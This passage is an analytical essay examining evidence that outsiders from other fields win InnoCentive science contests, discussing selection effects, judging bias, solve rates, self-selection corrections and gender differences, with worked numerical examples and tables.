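| 95% | 45 | 27.9 | 13.5 | 67% |
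| 99% | 9 | 27.2 | 6.3 | 81% |

The outsiders' ability is the same in every row. Their share of the wins rises because the firm's chemists get better at chemistry, which leaves fewer chemistry problems for other chemists to win. In reality the rise might be even steeper, since the problems that excellent chemists can't solve will be harder for other chemists too.

The result also depends on two other assumptions. First, staff have to be much worse at other-field problems than at home-field ones. If the firm also employed people from other fields and solved 95% of both kinds, it would post only 50 problems and outsiders would take 21% of the wins. Second, outsiders have to be better than insiders at some problems. If they solved only 5% of the other-field problems, the same as insiders, their share would fall to 29%. Selection by the firm can make an advantage on a small minority of problems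 look like a general one, but in this example it can't make outsiders appear to have an advantage when they have none.

Neither version of the study records how many of the posted problems needed another field's methods, so it is unclear how closely the real contests resemble the example. The many synthesis problems suggest that the proportion was lower than two-thirds. A weaker skew toward problems that needed outside methods would also fit the small gap between winners and losers that the survey found.

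### Do judges prefer unfamiliar ideas?

The firm affected the result again when its scientists chose the winners. They didn't know who had written each entry, but they could see what it proposed. Scientists who have spent two years trying catalysts will recognise another one, and may be more excited by something they haven't seen before.

Jeppesen and Lakhani raise this possibility. Since most firms had already worked hard on their problems and failed, they write, the choice of winners "might be biased towards 'out-of-field' solutions", meaning those that looked quite different from the firm's own attempts. They reply that firms wanted to solve real scientific problems and were willing to pay substantial sums, so the firms would probably have rejected outlandish entries they could not use.

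This is a good reply to the worry that firms paid for nonsense, but it is less convincing when a judge has to choose between two sensible proposals, one familiar and one not. For the 42% of problems that asked only for a written proposal, the seeker had no experimental result from the solver to judge by. When a contest required reduction to practice, judges had evidence that an entry worked, which left less room for taste. If a liking for novelty explained the outsiders' success, their advantage should be larger in contests for written proposals, but Jeppesen and Lakhani don't report that comparison.

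Judges may be right to prefer unfamiliar entries, because they know which approaches have already failed and can mark down entries that repeat them. This preference becomes a bias if they also dismiss an improved version that would have worked. Judges may also have the opposite bias and reject a good idea because nobody in the laboratory understands the method.

The half-point gap between winners and losers was small enough that a slight preference among judges could explain it. If the judges had faced two equally good entries for four of the 39 winners in the survey, and each time chose a solver who answered 6 on the distance scale over one who answered 1, reversing those four choices would remove the whole gap. There is no evidence that this happened, but the survey couldn't have detected it.

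Comparing contests with different judges might help test whether outsiders win because the firm's own scientists are tired of familiar ideas. By the 2010s, InnoCentive offered seekers an outside panel of experts to assess entries, and these experts would not have spent years on the seeker's failed approaches. If outsiders did just as well with outside panels as with the firm's own scientists, fatigue would be a less likely explanation. Mazzola and colleagues recorded which contests used a panel, but only to adjust their analysis of how many people entered.

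### Success where the staff have failed

A firm that has already solved 865 of its 1,000 problems might answer that none of this matters to it. It needs to know whether anyone can solve the other 135, not who would do best on all 1,000, and learning that outsiders can solve some of them is useful.

This is right, so when a firm's specialists have failed at a problem, and the firm can describe it, reveal it to strangers and test their answers, it is worth inviting people from other fields as well as more specialists. In the example, posting the problems raises the number solved from 865 to about 906. Insiders contribute about 14 of the extra solutions and outsiders about 28, so a contest open only to chemists would have missed most of them. Jeppesen and Lakhani similarly describe broadcast search as a complement to firms' other ways of looking for solutions.

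The same evidence doesn't show that outsiders are better than the firm's own specialists. The firm posted only problems its staff hadn't solved, so the staff's success rate on them is zero, and almost any other group would look good by comparison. Suppose that two equally skilled teams can each solve 80 problems out of 100, but not the same 80. If one team goes first, the other might solve 8 of the 20 left over. In that case, had they gone in the opposite order, the first team would have solved 8 of the 20 that the second team left.

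It also doesn't show that a contest was the firm's best next step. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data comparing contests with ordinary laboratory work on similar problems. Contests stayed open for an average of 166 days and offered about $30,000. In that time, the firm's staff or a consultant from another field might have found some of the solutions. But contests have one clear advantage, as Terwiesch and Xu point out, which is that the firm pays the prize only if it gets a solution it wants. A contest can therefore be a good bet for the firm even if nearly all the outsiders who enter lose.

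## What does it mean that about 30% of posted problems were solved?

Whether a contest is worth running depends on how often it produces a solution. In the InnoCentive study, seekers declared 49 of the 166 problems (29.5%) solved. The success rate for people and their entries was far lower than this rate for problems, and a solution that wins an award is not necessarily one a firm can use.

### What counted as solved

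Lakhani and colleagues classed a problem as solved if the seeker paid at least one award. An award means the seeker's scientists judged an entry good enough to buy, not that the firm went on to use it. Neither version of the study reports what became of the winning solutions. Little seems to have changed since. In *The catalytic effects of open innovation* (2025), Luminary Labs, a company that works on such contests, still sees a need for more practical surveys of their outcomes.

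The 166 postings also covered very different requests. Most were for a new synthesis, material or method, but one was for a commercial supplier of magnesium oxide, and another offered $5,000 in a search for formulation partners in China and India. Three of the seven biology problems were requests for lists of five suggested biological targets, one list each for obesity, inflammation and antibiotics. Seekers paid awards on five of the seven, so at least one of these lists counts as a solved problem, though "solved" may mean only that the seeker liked the suggestions.

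Some needs appear on the list twice. One posting offered $60,000 for a tested way to make an acrylic acid polymer, and another offered $15,000 for a written proposal for how to make it. If the firm had bought a proposal and nobody had then made the polymer, the data would show one problem solved and one unsolved, although the firm had only one need.

The count can miss successes too. In two cases, a solver's employer refused to release the rights to a solution, and Lakhani and colleagues left both out of their analysis. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that a firm may learn from a failed contest that it has split up the problem badly or is thinking about it the wrong way.

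### Large differences between disciplines

The overall rate hides a wide spread:

| Discipline | Problems | Average entries | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 71 | 9 | 22 | 31% |
| Formulation | 27 | 10 | 8 | 30% |
| Analytical chemistry | 16 | 13 | 1 | 6% |
| Polymers | 13 | 8 | 1 | 8% |
| Biochemistry | 11 | 5.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Biology | 7 | 9 | 5 | 71% |
| Molecular biology | 7 | 3 | 2 | 29% |
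| Materials science | 4 | 11 | 3 | 75% |
| Toxicology | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Structural diversity | 2 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Other | 5 | 35 | 4 | 80% |

Chance alone is unlikely to produce this much variation between rows. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.001, though this is approximate because several rows contain few problems. In biochemistry, analytical chemistry and polymers combined, 2 of 40 problems were solved, compared with 47 of 126 in the other fields.

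It isn't clear why solve rates differed between fields. Most biochemistry problems required reduction to practice (showing that the solution works), while most biology problems asked only for written proposals, which suggests that proposals were easier to win with. But about half of the analytical and polymer problems also asked only for proposals, and nearly all of those failed. In a regression on 132 of the problems, the type of solution required made no significant difference (p = 0.171). Problems with longer deadlines were less likely to end in an award (p = 0.002), probably because seekers allowed more time for problems they thought were harder.

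Two of the best-known success stories look different in light of the table. The food-grade polymer with four winners, including an aerospace physicist, is listed as a polymer problem, so it must be the only one of the 13 polymer problems that anyone solved. The pathology that a protein crystallographer explained appears to be one of the three toxicology problems, which drew about one entry each. If so, she had almost no competitors and can't have beaten many toxicologists in the contest, though her success still shows that she knew something the firm's toxicologists did not.

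### From 80,000 people to 75 awards

The chance of winning depends heavily on where the counting starts:

| Stage | People | Share who won |
|---|---|---|
| Registered by the end of the study | up to 80,000 | under 0.1% |
| Opened at least one problem statement | about 14,650 | 0.4% |
| Submitted at least one solution | 993 | 5.9% |
| Won at least one award | 59 | |

Most people dropped out before submitting anything for a seeker to judge. About 18% of those registered opened a problem statement, and about 7% of those who opened one submitted a solution. A rate calculated over everyone registered is a poor measure of ability because it includes people who never looked at a problem.

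The win rate per submission was 4.6%. The average problem drew 9.9 submissions, or about 1,640 in all, and seekers paid awards for 75 of them. This rate is lower than the 5.9% for people because the average submitter entered more than once and needed only one win to count as a winner.

### How a 5% chance becomes a 30% chance

A problem needs only one good entry. Suppose every entry has the same probability *p* of winning, whatever happens to the others. An entry fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* entries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

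chance of a solution = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 10 entries independently has a 4.6% chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.954¹⁰, or about 38%. A sizable share of problems can therefore be solved even though more than 95% of entries lose. The gap between the solve rate and the win rate per entry grows with larger crowds. For three health challenges that NASA ran in 2010, InnoCentive reported 128 submissions and three winning solutions. About 2% of the entries won, one for each challenge.

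The formula predicts that seekers would have declared about 62 of the 166 problems solved, 13 more than they did. It also predicts 76 awards, close to the actual 75, but the real awards went to fewer problems. Seekers paid between two and five awards on each of about 14 problems, or 29% of those solved, and these made up about 40 of the awards. Extra awards on the same problem don't raise the solve rate.

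Unequal difficulty would produce this kind of bunching. If half of the problems were impossible and each entry on the other half had a 9.2% chance, the average chance would still be 4.6%. With ten entries each, 62% of the possible problems would be solved, for an overall rate of 31%. That is close to the real figure, though other mixtures would fit as well. The results in analytical chemistry suggest that difficulty did vary this much. With 13 entries per problem, the formula predicts a solve rate of 46%, but the real rate was 6%.

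The number of entries per problem also varied, from none to 103. Ten more entries help a problem that already has 90 much less than a problem that has none. Entries from people who think alike are also not independent. Ten chemists who all propose the same catalyst will succeed or fail together, so they are closer to one entry than to ten. This strengthens the case for inviting people from many fields.

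Solved problems drew 16.8 entries on average and unsolved ones 7.0. More entries may lead to more solutions, as the formula implies, but easier problems may also attract more people. When Lakhani and colleagues also accounted for the variety of scientific interests among the entrants, the number of entries had no detectable effect (p = 0.882), while variety had a strong one (p = 0.002). They suggest that diversity matters more than numbers. That may be right, but the two are hard to separate, because each new entrant tends to bring new interests. Entrants also reported their interests by ticking boxes when they registered, so a varied list doesn't show that the winner came from outside the field.

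### What it takes to produce the best entry

Contests reward only the best entry. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examines what this means for the size of a contest, using data from 9,661 contests on TopCoder, where programmers compete to write software. Groups of up to 20 people had 75 minutes to work on the same problems as other groups, and automatic tests scored everyone's code. Unlike InnoCentive's records, the data therefore include the losers' results.

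Scores generally fell when a group had more competitors, presumably because each person had less chance of winning and so made less effort. The top score fell less than the rest. On problems that drew on several areas of knowledge, where it was harder to predict which approach would work, adding competitors raised the top score but lowered the typical one. Boudreau and colleagues didn't compare outsiders with insiders, but their results show that the winning entry can improve while the average entry gets worse.

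The same can be true of a group of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seeker scores entries and pays for any that reach 90. Specialists' scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Outsiders' scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 20, because some outsiders have very good ideas and many have no useful ones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a specialist's entry has to score at least three standard deviations above the specialists' average to win, which happens about once in 740 entries. An outsider's entry has to score only two above the outsiders' average, which happens about once in 44.

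Outsiders in this example win 17 times as often as specialists. Yet if the seeker picked one entry at random from each group, the specialist's would be better two times out of three. The win rates also depend on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 65, specialists would win more often than outsiders (31% against 23%), and at 70 the two groups would win equally often.

Even an accurate win rate doesn't show which group is better on average. Jeppesen and Lakhani think outsiders bring more varied approaches, but nobody knows whether outsiders' entries on InnoCentive varied more, because the data include only who won.

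Having more members helps a group in a different way, by raising its share of wins even if each member is less likely to win, as in the earlier example of the 90 outsiders and 10 chemists.

*Innovation Contests and Open Innovation* (2012) points out that solvers bear the risk of failure. Losing solvers in the survey reported spending an average of 33 hours on an entry. If that was typical, the roughly 1,570 losing entries took about 52,000 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work.

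### The 117 problems without a winner

The 117 unsolved problems had no winners, so a statistic such as "70% of winners came from another field" leaves out every attempt at them, whether by outsiders or insiders. These problems drew about 820 submissions, an average of 7.0 each and half of the total.

Those missing failures could reverse a comparison. Suppose that outsiders and insiders each submit 410 entries to the solved problems, and that outsiders win 45 of the 75 awards. Outsiders then have 60% of the wins, and their win rate on these problems is 11%, against 7% for insiders. Counting the 820 entries on unsolved problems lowers both groups' win rates but leaves the outsiders' share of wins at 60%. If outsiders wrote 700 of those entries, their overall win rate is 4.1%, below the insiders' 5.7%. If insiders wrote 700 of them, the outsiders' rate is 8.5%, against 2.7% for insiders.

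Jeppesen and Lakhani's comparison of winners and losers is better than a share of wins in this respect, because it includes people who tried unsolved problems. But their survey had no respondents for 61 of the 117 unsolved problems. This probably has a limited effect on the comparison, since those problems had drawn few entries.

The 29.5% also has no benchmark, because the study has no data on ordinary research into similar problems. A firm stuck on 100 problems could provide one by posting 50 of them, chosen at random, and continuing to work on the other 50. A 30% solve rate for the posted problems would be impressive if the firm's own scientists solved 10% of theirs in the same period, but not if they solved 40%.

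### Why the company's later figures are higher

InnoCentive and its present owner, Wazoku, have since published much higher success rates, all of them the company's own claims. In 2013, InnoCentive announced that nearly 75% of the public challenges that had closed in the past year "paid out a cash award". About a year later it gave a rate of 85% for its "premium" challenges, which The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, included in an index of facts about prizes. Wazoku (2025) states that InnoCentive has "solved 2,500+ challenges at a success rate of 80%", and the trade press repeated the claim, for example in *Innocentive brand returns as global crowdsourcing marks 25 years* (Knowles, 2025).

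The 2013 figure counts awards, as the study did. The other two figures aren't defined, and the 85% can't apply to every challenge up to then. A Malaysian university's page on InnoCentive reproduces the company's totals from about the same time: more than 2,000 external challenges and 1,500 awards. Even if each award went to a different challenge, 1,500 awards would cover only about 75% of 2,000 challenges.

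The same totals imply that fewer than 4% of entries won, slightly less than in the original study. Individual entrants were no more likely to succeed, but there were about twice as many of them per challenge. With 20 entries that each have a 3.75% chance of winning, the formula gives a solve rate of 53%, so larger crowds could explain part of the rise.

A change in the rules could explain much of the rest. In the early contests, the seeker never had to pay. According to Wazoku's *Types of Challenges*, a help page for solvers, "ideation" challenges, which ask for ideas rather than finished designs, guarantee at least one award, so their solve rate is 100% by definition. If 71% of challenges were of this kind and seekers paid out on only 30% of the others, the overall rate would be 80%, even if nobody got better at solving problems. Wazoku doesn't publish the actual mix. Better problem statements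 and a better choice of problems may also have helped.

Winning and being useful are also less closely linked in ideation challenges, because the seeker receives a licence to use every idea submitted, including those it doesn't pay for. By contrast, the firms in the original study gave up any right to use losing entries.

The problems have changed too. In September 2026, the challenges on Wazoku's home page, *Activating Human Intelligence To Grow Value*, included a "sonic identity" for the University of East London and a new cold cup for Starbucks. It is hard to say who would count as an outsider to either. A success rate that includes such challenges can't be used to update the 29.5% figure for chemistry and biology problems.

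Innocentive also says that 70% of its "ideas" come from fields and industries outside the problem area. If "ideas" means all entries, then outsiders would have written 70% of the entries and 70% of the successful solutions, the figure on Rader's NASA slide, so they would have no advantage.

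## Who decides to enter, and what does that do to win rates?

Both 70% figures describe people who chose to enter, and outsiders may make that choice differently from insiders. As in the earlier example of the chemists and physicists, outsiders may enter only when a problem resembles one they already know how to solve. The outsiders who enter would then be a more select group than the insiders who enter, and could win more often even if outsiders in general were far worse at such problems.

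### Two groups of 1,000 people

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A thousand insiders and a thousand outsiders read the same problem statements. Some people in each group have a good match, meaning they already know a method that might well work, and they have a 20% chance of winning if they enter. Everyone else has a lower chance, and the outsiders among them have the lowest.

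| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People with a good match (20% chance) | 100 | 20 |
| People without one | 900 (4% chance) | 980 (0.1% chance) |
| Entrants with a good match | 100 | 20 |
| Entrants without one | 300 | 10 |
| Expected wins | 32 | 4.01 |
| Win rate among entrants | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| Win rate if everyone entered | 5.6% | 0.5% |

The 400 insiders who enter get 32 wins (20% of 100 plus 4% of 300), and the 30 outsiders who enter get 4.01 (20% of 20 plus 0.1% of 10). Outsiders who enter therefore win about 1.7 times as often as insiders who enter, but if everyone entered, insiders would win about 11 times as often as outsiders.

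A good match helps both groups equally, and insiders overall are five times as likely to have one. Outsiders have a higher win rate only because two-thirds of those who enter have a good match, compared with a quarter of the insiders who enter.

Small changes in who enters can reverse the result, even when nobody's ability changes. If 31 of the 980 outsiders without a match had entered instead of 10, the outsiders' win rate would have fallen just below the insiders' 8%. If only 70 of the 900 insiders without a match had entered instead of 300, the two groups would have won equally often.

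### Does distance keep people out?

The example assumes that outsiders are much more reluctant to enter. Ihl, Kleer and Reerink tested this in *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing* with an experiment on real requests for proposals in nanotechnology. To measure how far each request was from each scientist's work, they applied a topic model, a statistical method that infers subjects from word patterns, to more than 900,000 scientific papers. They then randomly assigned each scientist near or distant requests and asked under which contract terms the scientist would submit a solution.

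Scientists paid less attention to the distant requests. They also wanted more money to work on them and the right to license their invention to other parties.

People who open distant problems on a real platform may be unusually curious or have more free time. The experiment randomly assigned the problems people saw, so distance itself must have made the difference.

Scientists close to the problem cared more about protective terms than distant scientists did, apparently because they wanted to guard knowledge in their home field. Ihl and colleagues had expected distant scientists to worry more about whether they would profit from their ideas. So insiders have reasons to stay out too, although the overall conclusion is that distant solvers are harder to attract. The experiment measured willingness to submit, not real entries, and it can't show whether the distant scientists would have won.

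Applications for research grants provide real-world evidence on who decides to enter. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites proposals on topics it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work, and found that even a small change takes a substantial amount. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. Funding mattered much less than similarity.

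A grant pays for work in advance and commits the scientist for years, while an InnoCentive entry might take a weekend, so distance probably deters people less in contests. But Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, perhaps by enough to offset the extra cost. Here too, the people who responded to a call were not typical of those who could have.

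InnoCentive's own records contain a hint of the same thing. People ticked about ten scientific interests on average, from a list of up to 60. If interests and problems were spread evenly over the list, a person's interests would match the discipline of about one problem in six. Among people who opened a problem statement, 37% had a match with the latest one they opened, and among those who submitted a solution, about 43% did. (The one-in-six figure is probably too low, because both the problems and the people leaned towards chemistry.)

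By these figures, about 9% of people whose interests matched the problem went on to submit something, compared with 7% of people whose interests didn't. The difference is modest, but the interests people ticked are only weakly related to how far they felt from a problem, so entry rates could easily differ more by felt distance. Much of the sorting may also have happened earlier, when people decided what to open from the weekly email.

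### How a falling curve can look like a rising one

Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success falls again at great distances, where people may never have entered. The true relationship would then be an inverted U, and their data would cover only its rising side.

They connect this to *optimal marginality*, a concept they take from the sociologist Neil McLaughlin. In his account, the best-placed person is far enough from a field to be free of its habits but close enough to understand the problem and find the resources to work on it. This theory is more modest than "the further the better" and fits the survey well, since the average winner placed the problem inside their own field.

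The survey found no significant curve in the effect of distance, but it covered only people who entered, so it does not rule out an inverted U among everyone who could have entered. Suppose that the earlier example also includes 1,000 people from a neighbouring field. Of these, 200 have a good match and a 20% chance, and the other 800 have a 3% chance. All 200 enter, along with 300 of the rest.

| | Insiders | Neighbouring field | Distant fields |
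|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate among entrants | 8.0% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Win rate if everyone entered | 5.6% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

In this example, a researcher with data only on entrants would see success rise steadily with distance. In the whole population, it rises slightly and then falls sharply. The entrant data omit 970 of the 1,000 people at the far end, which is where the advantage lies according to the popular version of the claim.

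### Why a higher success rate doesn't mean a higher standard

Outsiders may hold themselves to a higher standard before they enter, but we can't infer this from a higher win rate. Statisticians have studied the same problem, known as *infra-marginality*, in research on discrimination.

One common test for discrimination compares how often decisions about different groups turn out well. If police searches of white drivers find drugs or weapons more often than searches of black drivers, the police may be searching black drivers on weaker evidence. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) shows how this reasoning can fail. Suppose that every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying something illegal, and every black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%.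 They will find something in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers, even though they apply the same standard to both.

The success rate is an average over everyone above the cut-off, most of whom may be far above it. The rate therefore depends on how chances are spread within each group, as well as on where the cut-off is.

The same thing can happen when people decide whether to enter a contest. In the two-group example, suppose that everyone with at least a 3% chance of winning enters. All 1,000 insiders enter and 5.6% of them win, while only 20 outsiders enter and 20% of them win. The outsiders' win rate is more than three times as high, even though outsiders as a group are no more cautious than insiders and are much less able on average. This happens because an outsider has either a good match or almost no chance of winning, so the 3% rule screens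 out those without a good match.

Knowing how many people entered helps less than one might expect. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with the same observed rates. In both, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find something in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. But the first group faces a lower search cut-off than the second in one situation (30% against 35%) and a higher one in the other (30% against 25%).

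Gaebler and Goel (2025) prove a more encouraging result in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. If decision-makers select one group less often and that group also succeeds more often, then it must face a higher cut-off, provided that the group's share of people only rises or only falls as the chance of success increases. This condition is roughly true when the two groups are equally hard to sort, and they found that it held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions.

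Outsiders in contests may well be an exception. In the two-group example, outsiders make up all the people with a 0.1% chance, none of those with a 4% chance and one in six of those with a 20% chance. Their share falls and then rises, so the condition fails. This pattern arises because most outsiders have almost no chance and a few have exactly the right method, which is also the usual explanation of why broadcast search works. If that explanation is right, researchers can't rely on this theorem to infer outsiders' standards from their win rates.

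### What a selection correction can do

Jeppesen and Lakhani knew that self-selection could distort their results and used a statistical model to correct for it. The economist James Heckman developed the original method in the 1970s, and Van de Ven and Van Praag adapted it in 1981 for yes-or-no outcomes, such as winning.

The model has two equations. The first predicts who enters and the second predicts who wins:

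entry score = recorded factors + *u*

winning score = recorded factors + *v*

A person enters if their entry score is above zero, and an entrant wins if their winning score is above zero. The letters *u* and *v* stand for everything the researchers didn't record, such as having a promising idea or a free month. The model assumes each follows a bell curve.

If *u* and *v* are related, the people who enter are not typical. Someone who enters despite seeming unlikely to, given everything on record, must have had an unrecorded reason. If that reason was a good idea, it will also help them win, so *u* and *v* are positively correlated. If it was blind optimism, it won't help them win and might hurt their chances.

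Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between *u* and *v*, and let *s* be the part of the entry score that comes from recorded factors. The average of *v* across the whole population is zero, but among people who enter it is:

average *v* among entrants = ρ × φ(*s*) ÷ Φ(*s*)

Here Φ(*s*) is the person's chance of entering, and φ(*s*) is the height of the bell curve at *s*. The ratio φ(*s*)/Φ(*s*) is larger for people who were less likely to enter. It is about 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance of entering and 2.42 for someone with a 2% chance. The model estimates ρ together with the effects of the recorded factors, so that success due to who chose to enter isn't attributed to those factors.

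Jeppesen and Lakhani's first equation covered 12,786 people who had opened at least one problem statement. These people were more likely to submit a solution if they had opened more problems before or if their interests matched the problem's discipline. They were less likely to submit if the prize was larger, if the problem required reduction to practice, or if they were women. Having an Anglo-Saxon name made no detectable difference.

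### What this correction leaves out

The entry equation leaves out distance because only people who answered the survey rated it. The model can therefore correct for differences in entry between people with many previous problems and people with few, for example, but it cannot directly correct for differences between insiders and outsiders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people at the near end of the distance scale have a 10% chance of entering and people at the far end a 2% chance, and that ρ is 0.5 because good ideas lead people both to enter and to win. By the formula, far entrants then have an average *v* about 0.33 higher than near entrants (0.5 × (2.42 − 1.75)). The published coefficient of 0.087 per point adds up to 0.52 over the scale's six steps. Self-selection of this strength could therefore produce nearly two-thirds of the estimated effect, even if distance itself did not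 help.

The correction also misses any selection that happens before people open a problem statement. It covers only the step from opening a statement to submitting a solution, and most people who registered never opened one. If outsiders mostly drop out when they read the weekly email, most of them are missing from the data for the first equation.

A model of this kind also needs at least one factor that affects whether people enter but not whether they win. Without one, only the model's bell-curve assumption separates the effects on entering from the effects on winning. Jeppesen and Lakhani leave four factors out of the winning equation: the size of the prize, the requirement for reduction to practice, the number of problems opened before, and having an Anglo-Saxon name.

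None of these is convincing. Jeppesen and Lakhani themselves suggest that prizes and reduction to practice may reflect a problem's difficulty, which surely affects who wins. People who open more problems may also enter more contests, giving them more chances at the one win needed to count as a winner. Having an Anglo-Saxon name probably has no direct effect on winning, but it doesn't help here because it doesn't predict entry either.

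The estimates themselves are a reason for caution. If outsiders enter only when they have a good match, the unrecorded factors behind entering and winning should be positively correlated. The published correction term is instead −0.825, though the test statistics suggest that this is a transformed value and that the correlation itself is about −0.68. Taken literally, this means that people with unrecorded reasons to enter were less likely to win, as would happen if most entrants were too optimistic about their chances.

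If that were true, leaving distance out of the entry equation would make the published effect too small. But it would also mean that the people who stayed out were very good solvers. The model's 58% baseline chance of winning applies to a typical person, whether or not they entered. It is hard to believe that people who read a problem and didn't enter would have won more than half the time, when only 6% of those who entered did. More likely, the correction term reflects something else, such as differences in difficulty or in how many times people tried.

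Correcting for self-selection was still better than ignoring it, and the researchers used the data they had. But although the study "controlled for selection", it may not have accounted for the difference between outsiders who enter and outsiders who don't.

### Were some entrants counted as people who stayed out?

The published tables also seem to define entrants more narrowly than the text does. In the text, the first equation describes the decision to submit a solution, which 993 people made. In the tables, it seems to count only the 320 who also later completed the survey, and the other 673 submitters appear among the people who never entered.

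Several figures suggest that the analysis counted only 320 of the 993 submitters as having submitted. The summary statistics give the share of people who submitted a solution as 0.025, which is 320 out of 12,786. Counting all 993 would make the share 0.078. The regression table also lists 12,466 "censored" observations, people for whom the model has no outcome, and that is 12,786 minus 320. The other 673 submitters can't simply have been missing from the data, because the article states that everyone whose name the software couldn't classify had opened a problem statement without submitting anything.

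The correlations also suggest that the article counted only people who completed the survey as submitters. It reports a correlation of −0.025 between being a woman and submitting a solution. Counting only the 32 women and 288 men who completed the survey gives the same figure, while counting all 113 women and 880 men who submitted gives −0.034. This is an inference from the tables, and Jeppesen and Lakhani don't discuss it, but it is hard to see how else the numbers could arise.

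One defence of this approach is that the winning equation can use only people who answered the survey, and a selection model may treat everything that determines who is in the sample as a single step. But entering a contest and answering a survey about it are different decisions, and people may make them for different reasons. Winners were also twice as likely to complete the survey, so the contest's result influenced who counted as having entered.

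This affects what we can learn about entry from the first equation. About 59% of everyone who opened a problem statement had last looked at one that required reduction to practice, compared with about 41% of all submitters and 30% of survey respondents. The requirement does seem to put people off, but counting only respondents makes the gap look like 29 percentage points when it is closer to 18.

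### Women entered less often and won slightly more often

The study's figures for women show how self-selection can affect win rates, because they also cover people who opened a problem statement but didn't submit a solution. Women made up 15.6% of those who opened a problem statement, 11.4% of those who submitted a solution and 15.2% of the winners. The researchers inferred gender mostly from names, using software that disagreed with survey answers in 2.6% of cases.

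These percentages translate into the following approximate counts:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a problem statement | 1,995 | 10,790 |
| Submitted a solution | 113 | 880 |
| Won | 9 | 50 |
| Entry rate (submitters ÷ openers) | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Win rate among submitters | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Winners ÷ openers | 0.45% | 0.46% |

Among people who submitted a solution, women won 1.4 times as often as men. But women who opened a problem statement were less likely than men to submit a solution, so among everyone who opened one, women and men won about equally often.

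We would expect this if women and men were equally good overall but only the most confident women entered, which is one of the two explanations Jeppesen and Lakhani offer. In economic experiments they cite, women were less likely than equally able men to choose a winner-take-all competition. Talented women might also use contests to gain recognition they can't get elsewhere.

The counts fit this self-selection explanation at least as well as the idea that women's marginal position in science gives them a fresh view of problems. But nine winners are too few to show which explanation is right. The true win rate for women who opened a problem statement could plausibly be half the observed rate or nearly twice it. The women who registered and looked at problems may already have been an unusual group.

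The theorem from research on discrimination is more useful for comparing men and women than it was for outsiders. Men's and women's chances of solving a chemistry problem are probably spread in similar ways, so the theorem's condition may roughly hold. Women were clearly less likely to enter (p ≈ 0.0001) and seem to have won more often when they did. If both differences are real, the theorem implies that women required a better chance of winning before they would enter. But the difference in win rates could easily be due to chance, so this is only a hint.

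The selection model conflicts with the self-selection explanation. Women were less likely to enter, so if confident people both enter and win more, correcting for selection should reduce women's estimated advantage. The correction increases it instead, because the estimated correlation is negative. The reported 23.4% already includes this increase, which is the opposite of the adjustment implied by what Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest about confident women.

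The table has no data on distance for everyone who opened a problem statement, so nobody can check whether the same cancellation occurs. In the survey, the rough estimate was a 9% chance of winning for someone at the far end of the distance scale and 4% for someone at the near end. If people at the far end were less than about 45% as likely to enter as people at the near end, they would have won less often per person who opened a statement. Women were about 70% as likely to enter as men. Distance may well affect whether someone enters a chemistry contest more than gender does, so the larger gap needed here is plausible.

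InnoCentive could have filled in the missing row by asking people, when they accepted the contest's terms, how far the problem seemed from their own field. The researchers would then have known the distance for everyone who opened a problem statement, and would have had those answers before anyone knew who had won.

### Self-selection is how contests are meant to work

A defender of broadcast search could reply that this argument treats self-selection, the method's main strength, as a flaw. The firm doesn't know who has the right method, so it describes the problem and lets people decide whether they can help. A physicist with nothing to offer should not enter. Jeppesen and Lakhani give a similar account, in which people choose problems to which they can apply solutions they have already developed elsewhere.

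This is a good reply for a firm deciding whether to invite outsiders. In the two-group example, inviting the 1,000 outsiders brings in 30 entries and about four solutions, and the firm doesn't need to know how the other 970 would have done. Its scientists have to read seven or eight outsider entries for each solution, compared with 12 or 13 insider entries.

The contest results support an open invitation, which lets outsiders decide for themselves whether to enter, but they are a poor reason to staff a chemistry laboratory with physicists. A manager who assigned the problem to 30 randomly chosen outsiders could expect 0.15 solutions, compared with 1.7 from 30 randomly chosen insiders.

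Publicizing a contest more widely can also change the win rate. Suppose the firm reads that outsiders do better and runs a publicity campaign that persuades another 100 outsiders without a good match to enter. The outsiders' win rate falls from 13.4% to 3.2%, and the firm has to read 100 more entries to gain, on average, a tenth of a solution. A high win rate among a few self-selected outsiders doesn't mean that the next outsider to enter will do equally well.

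How well self-selection works also depends on how well people judge their own chances. On InnoCentive, 94% of submitters never won, so many were probably too optimistic, though some will have known the odds were long and tried anyway. The opposite mistake, skipping a problem they could have solved, is harder to see. If 10 of the 20 well-matched outsiders had skipped the problem because its title looked foreign to them, the firm would have lost about two solutions, but the win rate among outsiders who entered would still have been 10%. The experiment by Ihl and colleagues suggests that such losses do occur, since scientists paid less attention to distant problems. A firm that wants more solutions from outsiders may therefore do better by making it easy for them to recognise a match than by urging more of them to enter.

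## How far outside the field are the solvers called outsiders?

Someone who sees that a method they already use fits a problem in another field may not be much of an outsider. That depends on how researchers measure the distance between fields. Studies of contests have used at least four measures, which can give different results for the same person.

| Measure | What it compares | Who makes the judgement |
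|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | The problem with the solver's own idea of their field | The solver, after the contest |
| Interest match | The problem's listed discipline with the interests a solver ticked | The seeker and the solver, separately, before the contest |
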